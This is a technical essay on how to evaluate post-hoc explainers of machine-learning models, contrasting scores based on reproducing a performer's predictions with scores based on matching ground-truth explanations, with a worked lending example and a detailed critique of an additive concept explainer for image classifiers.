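# Judging post-hoc explainers: reproducing a model's predictions versus matching ground-truth explanations

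## What is being judged: performers, explainers and two kinds of score

A post-hoc explainer is a model or procedure that explains the predictions of another machine-learning model after that model has been trained. People use one when the trained model, often a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees, is too complicated to understand by inspection. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls the model being explained the performer and the second model the explainer. These terms are useful well beyond the paper's own explainer, an additive model for image classifiers.

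Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explainer. The rules a person reads off the tree are the rules that produce its predictions, so there is no gap between explanation and model to measure. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) calls this kind of explanation intrinsic. A post-hoc explainer is separate from the performer (the model it explains) and can misdescribe it.

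Researchers check for misdescription in two ways. The first is to measure how closely the explainer reproduces the performer's predictions, or how much uncertainty about those predictions remains once someone has the explainer's output. The second is to compare the explanation with a reference explanation they take as correct, usually called the ground truth. An explainer can get a perfect score on one check and zero on the other.

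### The forms explanations take

A surrogate is a simpler predictive model trained to imitate the performer, such as a small decision tree fitted to a neural network's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate for one prediction at a time. LIME deletes words or image patches at random, records the performer's output for each altered copy, and fits a short linear formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original.

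An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which calculates these numbers using a method from cooperative game theory. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. A rationale selects part of the input, such as two sentences of a film review, as the evidence for the prediction.

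The forms overlap. LIME's linear formula is a surrogate, and its weights are an attribution. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself, which makes it natural to score an explanation by how well it predicts.

### Distillation fidelity and perturbation fidelity

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another instead of on true labels. Distillation fidelity is how closely the explainer's predictions match the performer's. Where the predictions are classes, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same top label. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call it top-1 agreement. With $f$ for the performer's label and $g$ for the explainer's, over $n$ inputs:

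$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = g(x_i)\}$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the predictions are numerical scores, the usual measure is the squared error, the average of $(f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2$. Chen and colleagues train their explainer to minimize it.

Neither formula uses the true labels. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave them out of the explainer's training because the explainer should copy the performer even where the performer is wrong, and extra supervision would push it towards doing the task well. If the performer labels a husky as a wolf, an explainer that outputs "husky" is more accurate but less faithful to the performer than one that outputs "wolf".

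Accuracy can still distort the measure of how closely one model copies another. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with test accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. To correct for this, they train a second student (the distillation term for the copy) from an unrelated teacher and check whether the original student agrees with the original teacher more often than the second student does.

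They also distilled an image classifier into a network of identical design. As they added synthetic images to the distillation data, the student's agreement with its teacher rose but its accuracy on the test set fell. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it could not have been copying the teacher exactly.

Top-1 agreement is a coarse measure even of copying. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, point out that for language models it depends only on the final answer, not the intermediate steps. They also compared the written reasoning of teacher and student by word overlap, and found students that answered well without reproducing the teacher's steps.

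The literature also uses "fidelity" for another quantity. Many explanations, such as a heat map over a photograph, make no predictions to compare with the performer's. They do imply that some inputs matter more than others, and anyone who can run the performer can test that by changing the inputs. Perturbation fidelity measures how much the performer's output changes when someone alters or removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes erasure, the common version for text, in which deleting the top-ranked words should change the decision and deleting the bottom-ranked words should not. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a measure that holds the top $k$ features fixed, adds a little random noise to all the others, and averages the change in the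 predicted probability over many repetitions. A low score is better, because a large change means that the explanation left out something that mattered.

Distillation fidelity compares two models' outputs on the same input, while perturbation fidelity compares one model's outputs on two versions of an input. Researchers can therefore check whether a surrogate matches the performer on every record of a test set without altering any records. A heat map can identify the decisive pixels without making a prediction to compare with the performer's.

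### Remaining uncertainty, in bits

A looser version of the matching test, from information theory, measures only how much uncertainty about the performer's prediction remains once the explainer's output is known.

Take a lender's model that has decided eight applications, approving four and declining four. Someone who must guess the decision on a file picked at random is in the position of someone calling a fair coin, and that much uncertainty is one bit. The general measure is entropy, which for a prediction $Y$ with probabilities $p(y)$ is

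$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

An explainer now attaches a note to each file. The performer approved both files marked "strong", declined both marked "weak", and approved two of the four marked "mixed". A reader who sees "strong" or "weak" therefore knows the prediction, while a reader who sees "mixed" still has one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over the files is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. This is the conditional entropy of the prediction given the explainer's output $E$, written $H(Y \mid E)$. The reduction in uncertainty, $H(Y) - H(Y \mid E)$, is also 0.5 bits here, and is called the mutual information between the prediction and the explainer's output.

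A conditional entropy of zero means that some rule turns the explainer's output into the performer's prediction without error. This falls short of complete understanding, because the rule can be anything. An explainer that outputs "decline" for every file the performer approves and "approve" for every file it declines has a conditional entropy of zero, even though it never agrees with the performer. An explainer that prints the performer's decision in the corner of a meaningless picture also has a conditional entropy of zero.

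An explanation can also contain useful information that is not about the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heat map for text that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking explanations would make better decisions, even though none of the highlighted words played a part in the model's answer.

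### Three sources for an answer key

Comparing explanations with a ground truth avoids this problem only if the comparison measures the right property. Depending on where the ground truth comes from, it can measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the performer actually does, or plausibility, which is how well the explanation agrees with what people consider good reasons.

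A ground-truth explanation may come from human annotators, who draw boxes around the object in a photograph or highlight the key phrases in a review. Yang and colleagues classify such comparisons as "persuasibility", separate from fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they measure plausibility and should play no part in judging faithfulness, because explanations have to cover a model's mistakes too, and an annotator marks what the model *should* have used. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so a classifier gains accuracy by using the word even though no annotator would highlight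 it as evidence of atheism. A faithful explanation of that classifier would therefore score badly against human highlights.

An answer key can also come from the process that generated the data, since a researcher who writes the rule that assigns the labels knows which features they depend on. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish this from a ground truth about the model's behaviour, because the model may have learned a different rule. One of their own performers, a classifier of time series traced from the outlines of computer-drawn birds, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of only 0.63. A key taken from the labelling rule would count that performer's errors against the explainer. Such a key suits people who want to use a model to learn about the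 world. It measures faithfulness only to the extent that the performer has learned the rule, and plausibility only where the rule matches what people expect. Even when the rule is known, which features matter can be ambiguous, because suppressor variables have no link of their own to the label but help a model cancel noise in other inputs.

The ground truth that bears directly on faithfulness comes from the performer's own computation. In a logistic regression the weights can be read directly, and Dai and colleagues score an attribution by the share of its top $k$ features that are also among the $k$ features with the largest weights. They call this score "ground truth fidelity". For performers without readable weights, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the performer's original output minus its output after the component is removed. Perturbation tests use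 the same subtraction, but the synthetic bird images that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on include birds with missing parts in the training set. A picture without a beak is therefore not unusual for the performer, so the fall in its output reflects the missing beak rather than the oddity of the picture.

A correct argument for solving the task therefore can't replace a description of the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing the two, because the argument exists independently of how any particular model decides.

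### Two columns that always agree

Suppose the lender's records contain two columns, one for owning a home and one for paying property tax, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two entries are equal in every record so far, and half the applicants have a 1 in both. The performer approves exactly the applicants with a 1 for ownership. The explainer, a surrogate trained on the performer's decisions, uses only the tax column and presents property tax as the reason. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyses a stripped-down version of this performer, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with two binary inputs that are always equal.

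The explainer matches the performer on every one of these records, so the squared error is zero. The performer's decision has an entropy of 1 bit and a conditional entropy of 0 given the explainer's output, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The explainer therefore gets the best possible result on any score computed from predictions on these records.

We find the true attribution by intervening on an applicant with a 1 in both columns. Changing ownership to 0 lowers the performer's output from 1 to 0, while changing the tax entry to 0 leaves the output at 1. The true contributions are therefore 1 for ownership and 0 for tax, but the explainer's formula gives 0 for ownership and 1 for tax. With $k = 1$, the overlap score of Dai and colleagues is zero.

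Perturbation fidelity also reveals the explainer's error, since altering the tax entry, which the explanation marks as important, doesn't change the prediction. However, the test needs a record with ownership at 1 and tax at 0, and the lender has never had one. This is harmless if the performer is written out as a formula, but it is a real difficulty for a trained network, because the training data did not determine how the network behaves on such records. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that these evaluation points force a model to extrapolate, sometimes to physically impossible combinations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accepts the unrealistic inputs in order to find out whether a model depends on body-mass index or on weight.

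A reform then exempts some owners from the tax and makes the same proportion of tenants liable, so the columns no longer match for a certain share of new applicants. The performer and explainer do not change.

| Applicants with unequal entries | Matching predictions | Squared error | Conditional entropy | Overlap with the performer's true attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
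| 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |

At 50% the tax column carries no information about ownership, and the explainer does no better than chance. The bottom row could result from a clerical change, if someone began to enter 1 for "exempt" instead of 1 for "pays" while owners still paid and tenants still did not. Every prediction of the explainer is then wrong, but the conditional entropy is back at zero because an observer who knew of the reversal could recover each decision. The last column stays at zero throughout because the explainer had the wrong reason from the start. Stanton and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability, meaning that the distillation data may not be enough to distinguish students that will match the teacher on new inputs from students that will not.

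SHAP can give different attributions on the original records, depending on how an absent feature is defined. For the applicant with a 1 in both columns, the performer's output is ½ above its average, and SHAP divides that ½ between the columns. Lundberg and Lee define an absent feature through a conditional expectation, the average output among records that share the known entries. The tax entry is as informative as the ownership entry, so each column receives ¼. Janzing and colleagues average over all records regardless of the known entries, which corresponds to intervening on an input, and get ½ for ownership and 0 for tax. They argue that this marginal version is the right one for explaining a function. Both attributions sum to ½, as would one that gave all of it to tax, so requiring attributions to sum to the prediction doesn't help to choose between them.

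*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know why the model decided as it did, which calls for marginal values. In scientific discovery, the goal is to understand relations within the data, and conditional values can do better. The choice matters when a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless one, a case considered in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Both features then get the same conditional values, whichever one the model uses.

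Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give definitions in *Null importance* that lead to yet another result. One of them counts a feature as irrelevant if it has no mutual information with the outcome once all other features are known. If the outcome is the performer's decision, both of the lender's columns are irrelevant, because each makes the other redundant. Raskutti and colleagues want researchers to state which question a given definition answers, and do not look for one that is universally correct.

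### The dispute

People who insist on an answer key point out that an explanation is a claim about how a prediction came about, so a test that gives full marks to a false claim is not testing explanations. Scoring surrogates by their predictions relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. That assumption is false for the lender's records, and more records of the same kind would not help, since the columns agree in all of them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out more generally that explanations with similar fidelity can give inconsistent accounts of one model. An applicant who acts on the false explanation and arranges to pay property tax will still get no loan. A judge who believes that an explanation reflects a recidivism model's reasoning may be worse off with a plausible but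 unfaithful explanation than with none. Keys may be available only for simple or artificial performers, but if a method identifies the wrong reasons for those, there are no grounds for trusting it on performers whose reasons cannot be checked.

People who prefer to score reproduction reply that the weakness lies in the ground-truth explanations. Real performers come without them, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves hold that humans cannot supply them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use a definition of importance, and the definitions conflict even for a function as small as the lender's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question.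 Anyone can compare predictions without such a definition, on whatever inputs they care about, and the lender's explainer did fail once the test included applicants whose entries differed. On this view, the way to fix a misleading fidelity score is to test on a wider set of inputs. An explainer that matched the performer on every possible input, including unrealistic ones, would also have the same attributions under intervention, since those depend only on the outputs.

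## An additive explainer for image classifiers, scored both ways

Chen and colleagues scored the same explainers on how well they reproduced a performer's predictions and on how close their explanations came to a reference. The two kinds of score agree in one experiment and mostly conflict in the other. The performers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through successive layers of filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that slides across its input and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Filters in the low layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and filters near the top mostly respond to parts of objects. The work appeared as a preprint in 2018 and, with different metrics, at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019.

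### An earlier explainer network

Members of the same group had already built an explainer for CNNs, which didn't give separate numbers for separate concepts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, attached a second network to a middle layer of a trained CNN. This explainer sends the layer's feature maps along two tracks. Each filter in the "interpretable" track has to respond to a single part of one kind of object, such as a bird's head, while the "ordinary" track picks up the textures that the part filters miss. The explainer mixes the two outputs,

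$$x_{\text{enc}} = p\,x_{\text{interp}} + (1-p)\,x_{\text{ordin}}$$

and tries to rebuild from the mixture the features that the performer computes in its higher layers. Training minimizes the rebuilding error, rewards a large $p$, and penalizes part filters that respond in several places at once.

To see how much information the explainer lost, Zhang and colleagues fed the rebuilt features back into the performer. For three networks that each distinguished six animals, the classification error rose by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points. For the VGG networks, a family of CNNs, $p$ was roughly 0.8 to 0.96, so most of the signal came through the part filters. The distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks marked by people also varied less from image to image for the part filters than for the performer's own filters. This variation fell from 0.140 to 0.096 for AlexNet on one dataset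 and from 0.137 to 0.049 for VGG-16 on another.

None of these results measures how much the head or the torso contributed to a prediction. $p$ covers the whole interpretable track, and training directly increased it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the explainer on the true labels, and it made fewer errors than the performer on two of the three networks (5.22% against 6.12% for VGG-M). They declined to treat its features as an explanation, because it had not learned them from the performer.

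### A sum of contributions

Chen and colleagues wanted a number for each concept. Their explainer approximates the performer's score $\hat{y}$ for an image $I$, taken before the network turns scores into probabilities, as a sum:

$$\hat{y} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(I)\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of a detector for the $i$-th visual concept, $\alpha_i$ is that concept's weight and $b$ is a constant. The product $\alpha_i y_i$ is the concept's contribution. For one photograph of a bird, the explainer attributes 47.4% of the score to the torso, 17.8% to the head, 7.1% to the wing, and the rest to the legs and the joints between parts.

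The weights change from image to image, so this is not a linear model. For example, a performer might rely mainly on the head to recognize a standing bird, and give more weight to the wing when the bird is flying. A separate neural network, $g$, computes the weights. In the experiments, $g$ has 152 layers, far more than any performer, and its input is the feature map of the performer's top convolutional layer.

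In Experiment 1, the concepts are animal parts. Chen and colleagues used four CNN designs (AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16) and trained a separate network of each design to recognize each of six animals. The training method pushed every filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to a single part, so these filters could serve as the concept detectors. AlexNet has 256 such filters, and the other designs have 512 each. A person names the part each filter responds to. The head's contribution, for example, is then the sum of the contributions of all the head filters.

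Experiment 2 uses a VGG-16 network that estimates 40 attributes of faces in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Chen and colleagues explained its scores for "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young", each in terms of the other 39 attributes. An attribute can contribute by being absent. For example, if the network gives a face a negative score for "goatee", a negative weight makes that a positive contribution to "attractive".

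### Biased interpretation

The simplest way to train $g$ is to minimize the squared error alone:

$$L = \Big(\hat{y} - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i - b\Big)^2$$

Chen and colleagues use an explainer trained only on this distillation loss as their baseline. Its weakness is that the loss depends only on the sum of the contributions. Suppose $b$ is zero, the performer's score is 6, and the detectors for head, torso and tail output 2, 3 and 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give contributions of 2, 3 and 1 and a loss of zero. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 attribute the entire score to the head, and the loss is still zero. Each image provides only one equation for the 512 unknown weights of a VGG-16 explainer.

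The baseline usually used very few concepts and left out most of the filters that had responded strongly to the image. Chen and colleagues call this biased interpretation. They compare it to overfitting and suspect it happens because the explainer has too many parameters.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built a classifier around the same kind of sum. They point out that if the weights can depend on the input in any way, the model is no easier to interpret than an ordinary deep network. Restricting the weights helps only partly. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), each feature has its own small network and the prediction is the sum of their outputs, so no feature can affect another's contribution. But when features are correlated, as in the extreme case of the lender's two matching columns, training can still shift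 contributions between them and arrive at several different explanations.

The leftover error, which is the difference between the performer's score and the explainer's, depends heavily on how well $g$ has learned to set the weights. Chen and colleagues interpret this error as the limit of what the chosen concepts can represent, but a single concept with a nonzero value can produce any score if its weight is free. Since $g$ receives the performer's own feature map, it could in principle compute the score from that map and assign it to any concept. The error does change with the training method even when the concepts stay the same.

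### The prior loss and how slowly it fades

To prevent biased interpretation, Chen and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

$$\text{Loss} = L + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The vector $w$ contains prior weights, rough estimates of how strongly the performer's score depends on each concept in a given image. The term $\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w)$ penalizes the explainer for having weights that differ from $w$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The variable $t$ is the number of passes through the training data (epochs).

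In Experiment 1, $w_i$ comes from the gradient, the rate at which the performer's score changes when the activations of filter $i$ change slightly. In Experiment 2, the attributes share an internal layer of 4,096 numbers. To get $w_i$, Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of nudging that layer in the direction that most increases attribute $i$'s score, then divide the change in the target score by the change in the attribute's score. In both experiments they normalize the two vectors before comparing them, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. For the animals they also set negative prior weights to zero, reasoning that detecting a part should never count against detecting the whole animal.

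They acknowledge that $w$ rests on strong assumptions and is inaccurate. It is meant to steer the explainer away from a bad solution early in training and then give way to the distillation loss. With $\beta = 10$, the value for the animals, $\lambda$ falls from 10 in the first epoch to 1 in the hundredth. For the faces, the 2019 paper uses $\beta = 3000$, whereas Chen and colleagues' preprint used 0.2. With $\beta = 3000$, the formula gives a $\lambda$ that is still 300 after a hundred epochs and does not reach 1 until epoch nine million, so the prior guides the explainer throughout any realistic training run.

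Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a comparable penalty to keep their weights close to the gradient of the model's output with respect to the concepts. Their penalty doesn't fade, and it uses the gradient of the same model that makes the predictions and explains them, whereas Chen and colleagues have to take the gradient from one model and use it to constrain another.

### Scoring the predictions

Chen and colleagues use three measures of what they call explanation capacity. One is the explainer's classification accuracy, which they compare with the performer's. In Experiment 1, the explainers' accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 95.6%, and the performers' from 93.9% to 95.5%. On the face images, the explainers averaged 87.4% and the performer 90.2%.

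A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it copies another model, as the experiments of Stanton and colleagues showed. In another example, the explainer for VGG-16 was slightly more accurate than its performer (95.6% against 95.4%), and the baseline in the preprint's appendix reached 96.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have removed abnormal features connected with irregular images. They also chose the explainer's decision threshold to maximize its accuracy, which somewhat favors the explainer in the comparison.

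Relative deviation, a more direct measure, divides the absolute difference between the two scores for an image by the range of the performer's scores over all images. Its average in the preprint's Experiment 1 was between 0.036 and 0.050 for every explainer. The new method deviated less than the baseline on three designs and more on VGG-16.

The last measure is the conditional entropy of the performer's score given the explainer's, $H(\hat{y} \mid y)$, where $y$ without a subscript is the explainer's total. Since scores are continuous, this is differential entropy, which replaces the sum over outcomes with an integral. It can be negative, and it depends on the units of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten adds $\ln 10$ to the entropy.

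Chen and colleagues assume that the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the density is

$$-\ln p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Entropy is the average of this quantity. The average of $(x-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ by definition, so the last term averages to ½, and

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$$

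The entropy of a Gaussian therefore depends only on its variance. Chen and colleagues write the performer's score as the explainer's score plus a residual, $\hat{y} = y + \epsilon_y$, and report the entropy of the residual as $H(\hat{y} \mid y)$. Subtracting the entropy of the performer's score cancels the constants and the units, which leaves a share of unexplained variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{\sigma^2_{\hat{y}}} = e^{\,2\left[H(\hat{y}\mid y) - H(\hat{y})\right]}$$

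For "heavy makeup", $H(\hat{y})$ is 0.80. The baseline's residual has an entropy of −0.50, so the exponent is 2 × (−1.30) = −2.6 and about 7% of the variance remains unexplained. The new method's residual has an entropy of 0.05, which gives an exponent of −1.5 and leaves about 22% unexplained. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms. These percentages assume natural logarithms; with base 2, they would be about 16% and 35%.

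The variance of the residual is its mean squared error after removing any constant offset, so $H(\hat{y} \mid y)$ is nearly the distillation loss on a logarithmic scale. The baseline was trained only on the distillation loss.

### Scoring the contributions

For correctness, Chen and colleagues need a reference explanation of the performer, and they use a different one for each of two metrics.

The reference for animal parts comes from ablation, which means switching off a component and observing the effect. They remove the activations of all the filters belonging to a part $p$, record the fall in the performer's score, $\Delta y_p$, and share out the original score in proportion to the falls:

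$$y^*_p = y\,\frac{\Delta y_p}{\sum_{p'} \Delta y_{p'}}$$

Suppose a dog scores 10, and the score falls by 4 without the eye filters, by 3 without the mouth and nose filters, and by 1 without the torso filters. Scaling these falls to add up to 10 gives reference contributions of 5, 3.75 and 1.25. The error for a part is the average absolute difference between the explainer's contribution and the reference, divided by the average size of the score. Chen and colleagues calculated it only for dogs. The average error over five parts was 0.164 for the baseline and 0.089 for the new method.

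The other metric covers every concept in both experiments. It is the conditional entropy $H(c^* \mid c)$, where $c$ is the vector of the explainer's contributions and $c^*$ the vector of reference contributions. The reported value is the entropy of the residual, which is again assumed to be Gaussian, so a lower value means the explanation is closer to the reference. The size of the values suggests they are averages per concept.

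The table shows the share of the performer's variance that each explainer leaves unexplained, calculated from the published entropies using natural logarithms. It also shows the published entropies for the contributions.

| Performer or attribute | Unexplained variance, baseline | Unexplained variance, new method | Entropy of the reference contributions | Entropy of their residual, baseline | Entropy of their residual, new method |
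|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.6% | 0.4% | −1.18 | −1.35 | −2.39 |
| VGG-M | 7.4% | 1.2% | −1.71 | −1.79 | −2.34 |
| VGG-S | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.51 | −1.43 | −2.25 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8% | 0.5% | −3.74 | −1.96 | −4.79 |
| Attractive | 29% | 41% | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Heavy makeup | 7% | 22% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Male | 3.3% | 3.8% | 0.83 | 1.76 | −0.40 |
| Young | 28% | 27% | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.77 |

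In Experiment 1 the new method does better on both scores for all four designs. Its better prediction score is surprising, because prediction was the baseline's only objective. A likely reason is that a 152-layer network can easily overfit, and the prior limits this. Chen and colleagues write that their method did "a bit worse" than the baseline at predicting the performer's score, but their figures show this only for the faces.

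The two scores favor different explainers for three of the four face attributes. The baseline predicts the performer's output better for "attractive", "heavy makeup" and "male", while the new method is slightly better for "young". But the baseline's contributions are further from the reference for all four attributes, with an average residual entropy of 1.65, against 0.48 for the new method.

### A reference built from the training signal

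The conflict matters only if the reference is a good one. Chen and colleagues have no direct access to the true contributions in a nonlinear network, so they approximate them as

$$c^* \approx y \circ w\,\frac{\lVert \alpha \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $y$ now stands for the vector of concept values and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The $w$ in this formula is the vector of prior weights. Training pulls the new method's weights towards $w$, and the test then measures how close they are to $w$. The baseline never had any contact with $w$. The new method would have an advantage on this metric even if the prior weights were completely wrong, and at $\beta = 3000$ the pull towards them is very strong.

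The prior weights may well be wrong for individual images. In the preprint's appendix, Chen and colleagues call an earlier method's assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to the gradient "quite problematic". They accept the assumption for explanations that summarize many images, where errors on single images matter less. But the prior weights in Experiment 1 are gradients, and $c^*$ uses them as the reference for single images.

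The formula also contains $\lVert \alpha \rVert$, the overall size of the weights of the explainer under test, so the reference is rescaled for each explainer. The baseline and the new method should then have reference contributions with different entropies, but the paper gives only one value per performer. This makes it unsafe to convert the last three columns of the table into shares of unexplained variance.

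There is a further problem with the name of the metric. Once $c$ is known, uncertainty about $c^*$ is the same as uncertainty about the residual $\epsilon = c^* - c$. Knowing $c$ can reduce the average uncertainty about the residual but cannot increase it. Therefore

$$H(c^* \mid c) = H(\epsilon \mid c) \le H(\epsilon)$$

The published figure is $H(\epsilon)$, an upper bound on the conditional entropy. A true conditional entropy cannot exceed $H(c^*)$, but the baseline's figure exceeds it in five of the eight rows. For VGG-16, the baseline's figure is −1.96, while $H(c^*)$ is −3.74. Measured against a fixed reference, an explainer that assigned zero to every concept would have scored −3.74 on VGG-16 and beaten the baseline.

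The entropy of the residual is a better measure of correctness than conditional entropy. An explainer that got the size of every contribution right but every sign wrong would have the lowest possible conditional entropy, just like one that reverses every lending decision. Its residual, however, would have four times the variance of the reference, which would reveal the mistake. The metric measures the squared distance from the reference on a logarithmic scale, so its usefulness depends entirely on the quality of the reference.

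### The evidence that does not depend on the prior

The part-level errors are better evidence because ablation does not use $w$, but they are less impressive when examined closely. The error of 0.089 comes from an explainer trained with $\beta = 25$. With $\beta = 10$, which Chen and colleagues say they used for all the explainers in Experiment 1, the average error is 0.100.

| | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
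|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| New method, β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| New method, β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

At $\beta = 10$, nearly all of the improvement comes from the eyes, mouth and nose, while the errors for the torso and legs are slightly larger than the baseline's. Still, the prior halves the baseline's error for the eyes, which is 0.399, or about 40% of the average score.

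Ablation is itself a convention for defining a contribution. If the eyes or the nose alone would be enough for a high score, removing either one changes the score little, so the reference gives both too small a share. Ablation is also somewhat related to the gradient, since ablation measures the effect of removing a filter and the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) shows that if the part of the model that turns concepts into a score is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), removing a concept gives the same contribution as multiplying its value by the gradient. Otherwise the results can differ. AlexNet and the VGG networks have several nonlinear layers above their top convolutional filters, so for them the ablation test is at least partly independent of the prior.

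In the preprint, Chen and colleagues calculated the entropy of the concepts' shares of the total absolute contribution instead of $H(c^* \mid c)$, and treated low entropy as a sign of biased interpretation. If $k$ concepts contribute equally, this entropy is $\ln k$ (again assuming natural logarithms), so exponentiating it gives an effective number of concepts. For VGG-16, the baseline's entropy of 4.392 corresponds to about 81 of the 512 filters, and the new method's 5.932 to about 377.

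This measure avoids the circular reference, but it rewards spreading contributions out whether or not the performer does so. An explainer that gave every concept the same contribution would get the maximum score. If a performer relied on only three filters, a correct explanation would look badly biased. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the metric is not directly related to the ground truth.

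For the faces, the baseline's average entropy was 3.142 and the new method's was 3.201, or about 23 and 25 effective concepts out of 39. The baseline was hardly more concentrated than the method designed to correct it. At least in the preprint's version of the experiment, then, the problem that motivated the prior was large for the animals but barely visible for the faces.

The conflict in Experiment 2 therefore has little support. The only ablation results are for dogs, where both kinds of score favour the new method. For the faces, the claim that the baseline's explanations are less correct rests on a reference made from the prior weights. The baseline may be worse, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

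Other papers handle the lack of a reference differently. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, proposes metrics that do not need annotated explanations. *CE-FAM* (2025), which presents another concept-based explainer for image classifiers, evaluates the contributions only by inspecting examples.

### Correctness before capacity

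Chen and colleagues say they care more about an explanation's correctness than its capacity. They do not aim for an extremely low $H(\hat{y} \mid y)$, because they regard limited power as a property of the concepts that they should measure and report. On this view, accepting 22% unexplained variance instead of 7% is reasonable if the contributions become more accurate.

A controlled experiment by Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, supports this priority using a case where the correct explanation is known. They explained only the last layer of an image classifier. Because that layer is linear, its weights supply a perfect set of concepts and a perfect importance for each. They then kept the concepts and replaced the importances with random numbers. A measure from earlier work still gave a perfect score, because it rebuilds the classifier's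 internal features from the concepts and never uses the importances. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure predicts the class scores from the concepts and importances together. With random importances, these predictions still matched the classifier's top label on 97.5% of images, but the rank correlation between the predicted and actual class scores fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

Top-label agreement was just as misleading for real explainers. One method matched the performer's top label on 98.9% of images but put about 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja therefore compare the scores for every class and require the calculation to use the explanation's importances.

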